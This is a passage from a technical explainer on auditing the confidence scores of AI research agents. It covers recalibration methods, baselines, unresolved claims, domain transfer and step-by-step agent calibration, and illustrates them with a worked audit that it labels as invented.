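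Another option is the estimate in *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't have the upward bias. The method fits a correction on some of the claims and uses it on the others only to predict whether each score is too high or too low. The outcome is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. Each of the other claims contributes the score minus the outcome when the correction would lower the score, and the outcome minus the score when it would raise it. The estimate is the average contribution. For example, a claim with a score of 0.9 that the correction would lower contributes −0.1 if it is correct and 0.9 if it is wrong. In a calibrated system, nine in ten such claims are correct, so the contributions average zero. In a miscalibrated system, the estimate is on average no higher than the true error, and it can be lower if the correction gets some directions wrong.

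### Fitting a correction

In the invented audit, the system used only three scores. The table shows the outcomes for the fitting and test claims and the scores after Platt scaling.

| Raw score | Correct among fitting claims | After Platt scaling | Correct among test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 43 of 76 (57%) | 0.56 | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| 0.85 | 27 of 72 (38%) | 0.38 | 24 of 70 (34%) |
| 0.70 | 9 of 52 (17%) | 0.17 | 10 of 50 (20%) |

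Platt scaling chooses the two constants in its curve, A and B, to minimize the total penalty over the fitting claims. The penalty for each claim is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the curve assigned to the actual outcome. A corrected score of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11 if the claim is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. Here, A = 7.35 and B = −6.73 give the lowest total.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score, so it doesn't assume a particular curve. It starts with the share of correct claims at each raw score and merges neighbouring scores whose shares are in the wrong order. If 12 of 40 claims scored 0.80 were correct (30%), but only 15 of 60 scored 0.85 (25%), both scores would become 27 out of 100, or 0.27. In the audit the shares are already in order, so isotonic regression would give 0.57, 0.38 and 0.17, almost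 the same as Platt scaling.

The choice of recalibration method often matters little. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or histogram binning changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that isotonic regression often reduced the ECE most on mathematics questions. With very few claims, even Platt scaling can fail. Afrin and Shihab fitted it on 24 claims at a time, and in a fifth of the fits the curve was almost flat, so every claim got nearly the same score.

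The correction lowers the ECE on the test claims from 0.46 to about 0.025. Even a perfectly calibrated system would have an average ECE of about 0.045 with groups of these sizes, so there is no evidence of remaining miscalibration. However, the audit is too small to rule out an error of a few points. The Brier score falls from 0.434 to 0.219, and the AUROC stays at 0.66.

### The baselines a score has to beat

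The simplest baseline uses the base rate as the probability that each claim is correct. The auditors calculate this rate from the fitting claims, where 79 of 200 were correct, so that the baseline doesn't use the test results. Giving every test claim 39.5% produces a Brier score of 0.238. The raw scores did much worse than this, and the corrected scores did slightly better.

A second baseline is one agent alone, recalibrated in the same way. Elahi and colleagues used separate questions to choose the better of two agents, then compared its confidence with that of the better agent after a debate. They measured the accuracy of the remaining answers as they dropped the least confident ones. With stated confidence, ordinary debate did worse than the single agent on four of five benchmarks. A third baseline is the agreement score of repeated samples from one model, with as many samples as the debate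 makes model calls. Without this baseline, a gain from extra computation could be mistaken for a gain from discussion.

The last baseline is a classifier that is given only the question. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) used a separate text model to convert trivia questions into lists of numbers, then trained a classifier on those lists to predict which questions a language model would answer correctly. On new trivia questions, the classifier did slightly better than a probe that read the language model's internal state, but it did much worse than the probe on most other subjects. A confidence score that can't beat such a classifier may only reflect which questions are hard.

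The invented results for the audit are:

| Score, after correction | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for every claim | 0.238 | 0.50 |
| Classifier that sees only the protein | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| Agreement of repeated samples | 0.222 | 0.64 |
| One agent alone | 0.221 | 0.65 |
| Full system | 0.219 | 0.66 |

The full system's scores contain some information, but its lead over a single agent is tiny. To test whether that lead could be due to chance, the auditors calculate the difference between the two methods within each bootstrap sample. Comparing a separate interval for each method is less sensitive because it ignores the fact that both were tested on the same proteins, some easy and some hard.

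The classifier gives all five compounds for a protein the same score, so its AUROC of 0.60 comes entirely from telling easy proteins from hard ones. Some of the system's AUROC of 0.66 may come from this too. The auditors can check by pairing correct and incorrect claims about the same protein and counting how often the correct one has the higher score. Someone choosing among compounds for one protein needs this figure more than the overall AUROC.

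### Claims that never resolve

The 42 test proteins produced 210 claims, but the tables include only 200. The laboratory could not test the other ten because the compounds would not dissolve. All ten claims had a score of 0.95. Without them, 55% of the claims with that score were correct. The figure would be 49% if all ten were wrong and 60% if all ten were right. The auditors should report this range, because insoluble compounds may differ from the others.

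The range can be much wider. Lin and colleagues scheduled 512 runs of an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B in a simulated household but lost 96 when the program that checked the agent's progress took too long. The agent succeeded in 32% of the remaining 416 runs. Its success rate over all 512 could have been from 26% to 45%, depending on how many of the lost runs would have succeeded.

An unresolved claim can sometimes be given a natural outcome. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues counted the 12 of 300 runs that ended without an answer as failures. That makes sense for an agent whose task was to answer, but an assay that never ran gives no evidence about whether the compound works.

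Auditors introduce a related bias when they test only the claims that resolve quickly. Suppose a system gives 0.9 to 100 claims. Forty can be settled within a month from existing databases, and 36 of those are correct, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. The other 60 need new experiments, and if only half of them are correct, the true accuracy is 66%. The claims that resolve quickly may be the ones closest to what the model has already read.

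To avoid this, auditors can choose claims at random when the system makes them, pay to settle each one, and set a deadline in advance. They can test a larger share of claims at some scores than at others. A laboratory that is reluctant to spend money on low-scoring compounds could test every claim scored 0.95 and a random fifth of those scored 0.70, then count each tested 0.70 claim five times. The estimates for the low scores would be less precise but not biased.

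### From the counts to a likelihood ratio

Of the 200 test claims that resolved, 78 were correct and 122 were wrong. The system gave 0.95 to 44 of the correct claims (56.4%) and 36 of the wrong ones (29.5%), so the likelihood ratio of that score is 56.4 ÷ 29.5, or 1.9. The same calculation gives likelihood ratios of 0.82 for a score of 0.85 and 0.39 for a score of 0.70.

If all the claims were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.9 would run from 1.4 to 2.7. A rough allowance for clusters of five with a correlation of 0.3 widens it to between 1.2 and 3.1, and a bootstrap over proteins would replace this approximation in a real audit. The ten untested compounds could also move the estimate itself, to 1.6 if all of them were wrong or 2.1 if all were right. The auditors could report:

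"For this version of the system, a score of 0.95 had a likelihood ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.2 to 3.1) on 42 proteins, where 39% of claims were correct. Ten claims were never settled, and the estimate could range from 1.6 to 2.1 depending on how they are resolved."

A reader with a similar protein can start from the base rate of 39%, or odds of 0.64 to 1. Multiplying by 1.9 gives odds of about 1.2 to 1, a probability of 55%.

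### New domains, versions and group sizes

Testing whether a correction still works in a new setting requires outcomes from that setting. Afrin and Shihab ran this test on eight small LLM judges and eight types of task, including mathematics, summaries and computer code. They fitted a correction on one type of task and applied it to another, in 448 combinations. They also tried temperature scaling, which in this version divides the log-odds of a score by one constant. The table shows how often correcting the scores gave a worse Brier score than leaving them alone.

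| Correction | Fitted on another task (24 claims) | Fitted on the new task (16 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

Sixteen claims from the new task were more useful than 24 from another task. But much of the difference between 34% and 9% comes from the method, because temperature scaling, which has only one constant to get wrong, transferred fairly well. However, it can't move a score across 50%, so it could not have turned 0.85 into 0.38 in the invented audit.

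Better judges gained less from corrections fitted on another task. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task made the scores worse in 55% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the Brier score (lower is better) by 0.052 on average, while fitting on 16 claims from the new task lowered it by the same amount. The frontier result comes from only one model, with 40 claims per task.

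Other studies had better results. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted Platt scaling on each of three datasets and applied it to the other two, which improved calibration for every pair. In *Pinocchio* (2026), about 100 outcomes from an unfamiliar domain were enough to restore calibration, but the scores still separated right from wrong answers less well than in familiar domains. Recalibrating on new outcomes can therefore correct scores that are too high or too low without restoring their likelihood ratios.

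Afrin and Shihab show that a system's calibration can change even when its accuracy doesn't, so unchanged accuracy is not enough reason to keep an old correction. Suppose half the claims score 0.25 and half 0.75, and the scores are perfectly calibrated, so overall accuracy is 50%. In a new domain, 75% of the low-scoring claims and 25% of the high-scoring ones are correct. Accuracy is still 50%, but every score is now off by 50 points. The distribution of scores hasn't changed either, so no check that uses only unlabelled claims could detect the problem.

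To run the transfer test, the auditors apply the old correction, unchanged, to perhaps 100 claims from the new setting. They compare its Brier score with those of the raw scores and of a correction fitted on part of the new claims. They should repeat the test after a model update or a change in the number of agents. For example, a majority's agreement score is either 0.67 or 1 with three agents, but it can be 0.57, 0.71, 0.86 or 1 with seven, so a correction fitted on three agents has no data for most of the seven-agent values.

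Rules for combining agents' scores also depend on which agents are in the group. Elahi and colleagues multiply the combined log-odds of two agents by a discount fitted on known outcomes (median 0.65). If two agents agree with confidences of 0.70 and 0.90, the median discount lowers their combined score from 0.95 to 0.88. Adding a third agent would introduce new correlations, so the discount would need refitting.

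Any threshold for accepting claims also needs rechecking after recalibration. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, the rule accepted answers that scored at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss from 0.51 to 0.73, even though such corrections usually improve the Brier score.

### Agents that work in many steps

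In the protein audit, each claim has one score. But an agent that searches, reads and calculates may update its confidence at every step, and a supervisor may use those scores to decide whether to stop it. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed a protocol for testing such scores, which compares the agent's stated chance of final success at each step with whether the run succeeded.

They tested it on 300 HotpotQA questions, with an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B that could take at most six steps. The gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means overconfidence.

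| Step | Runs that reached it | Average stated chance | Runs that succeeded | Gap | Gap after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 |

Isotonic regression reduced the ECE for all steps combined from 0.125 to 0.028, but the agent was still badly overconfident in the long runs, where a warning would be most useful. Few runs last that long, so they barely affect the overall figure. The protocol therefore requires the signed gap between confidence and accuracy at each step.

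Lin and colleagues also checked whether the worst step's ECE alone would have revealed the problem. Among steps with at least 30 runs, the worst step's ECE was 2.3 times the overall ECE before correction. The typical ratio in simulations of a perfectly calibrated agent was 2.2, so the ratio alone is no evidence of a problem. However, the signed gap's change from underconfidence to overconfidence appeared in every bootstrap sample.

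The baseline in this protocol is a simple model whose only input is the current step number. On the household tasks, with up to 50 steps, it had an AUROC of 0.76 for an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.53 for the agent's stated confidence. The baseline must not be given the run's final length, because that would reveal much of the outcome. In the HotpotQA experiment, runs that ended after three steps succeeded 77% of the time, and those that used all six succeeded only 13% of the time.

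An audit should report the Brier score and the AUROC alongside a calibration measure such as the ECE. With Llama-3.1-8B, recalibration lowered the ECE on the household tasks to less than 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498. The original confidence scores tended to be higher for runs that failed. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of the scores, so it gave nearly every run the same score. The recalibrated scores, like System X's in the first section, were well calibrated but didn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

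If the agent normally uses its confidence to decide when to stop, the auditors should switch that rule off during the test. Otherwise they won't learn how the runs stopped by the rule would have ended.

### Turning a novelty score into a probability

The same procedure works for novelty scores if they predict a definite event. For example, the event could be that a specialist searches named databases for four hours and finds no work published before the system proposed the idea that already contains the idea's central contribution. The auditors write down what counts as the central contribution and how close earlier work must be to count as a match. The specialist sees neither the score nor the system's list of related papers.

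The auditors then group the ideas by score and count the searches in each group that found nothing. If 70% of the searches for ideas scored 8 out of 10 found nothing, this suggests that an idea with an 8 has a 70% chance of an empty search. To know that figure to within 10 percentage points, the auditors need about 81 ideas with that score, which would take more than 320 hours to search. Two specialists should search for some of the same ideas, because if they often disagree, the result depends heavily on who searches.

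Specialists can miss earlier work, so an empty search doesn't prove that an idea is new. The auditors can estimate how often this happens by adding 30 disguised copies of published ideas, like those in the source-removal tests, without telling the specialists which they are. If the specialists find the source of 24, they catch about 80% of copies. The searches found earlier work for 30% of the ideas scored 8, so the true share is about 30 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%. That means about 62% of the ideas are new in this sense.

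With only 30 planted copies, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 63% to 90%, which implies that between 52% and 67% of the ideas are new. Allowing for chance in the searches themselves would widen that range. Real overlaps are probably harder to find than planted copies, as Liu and Zhai found for automated scores, so the true share of new ideas may be lower.
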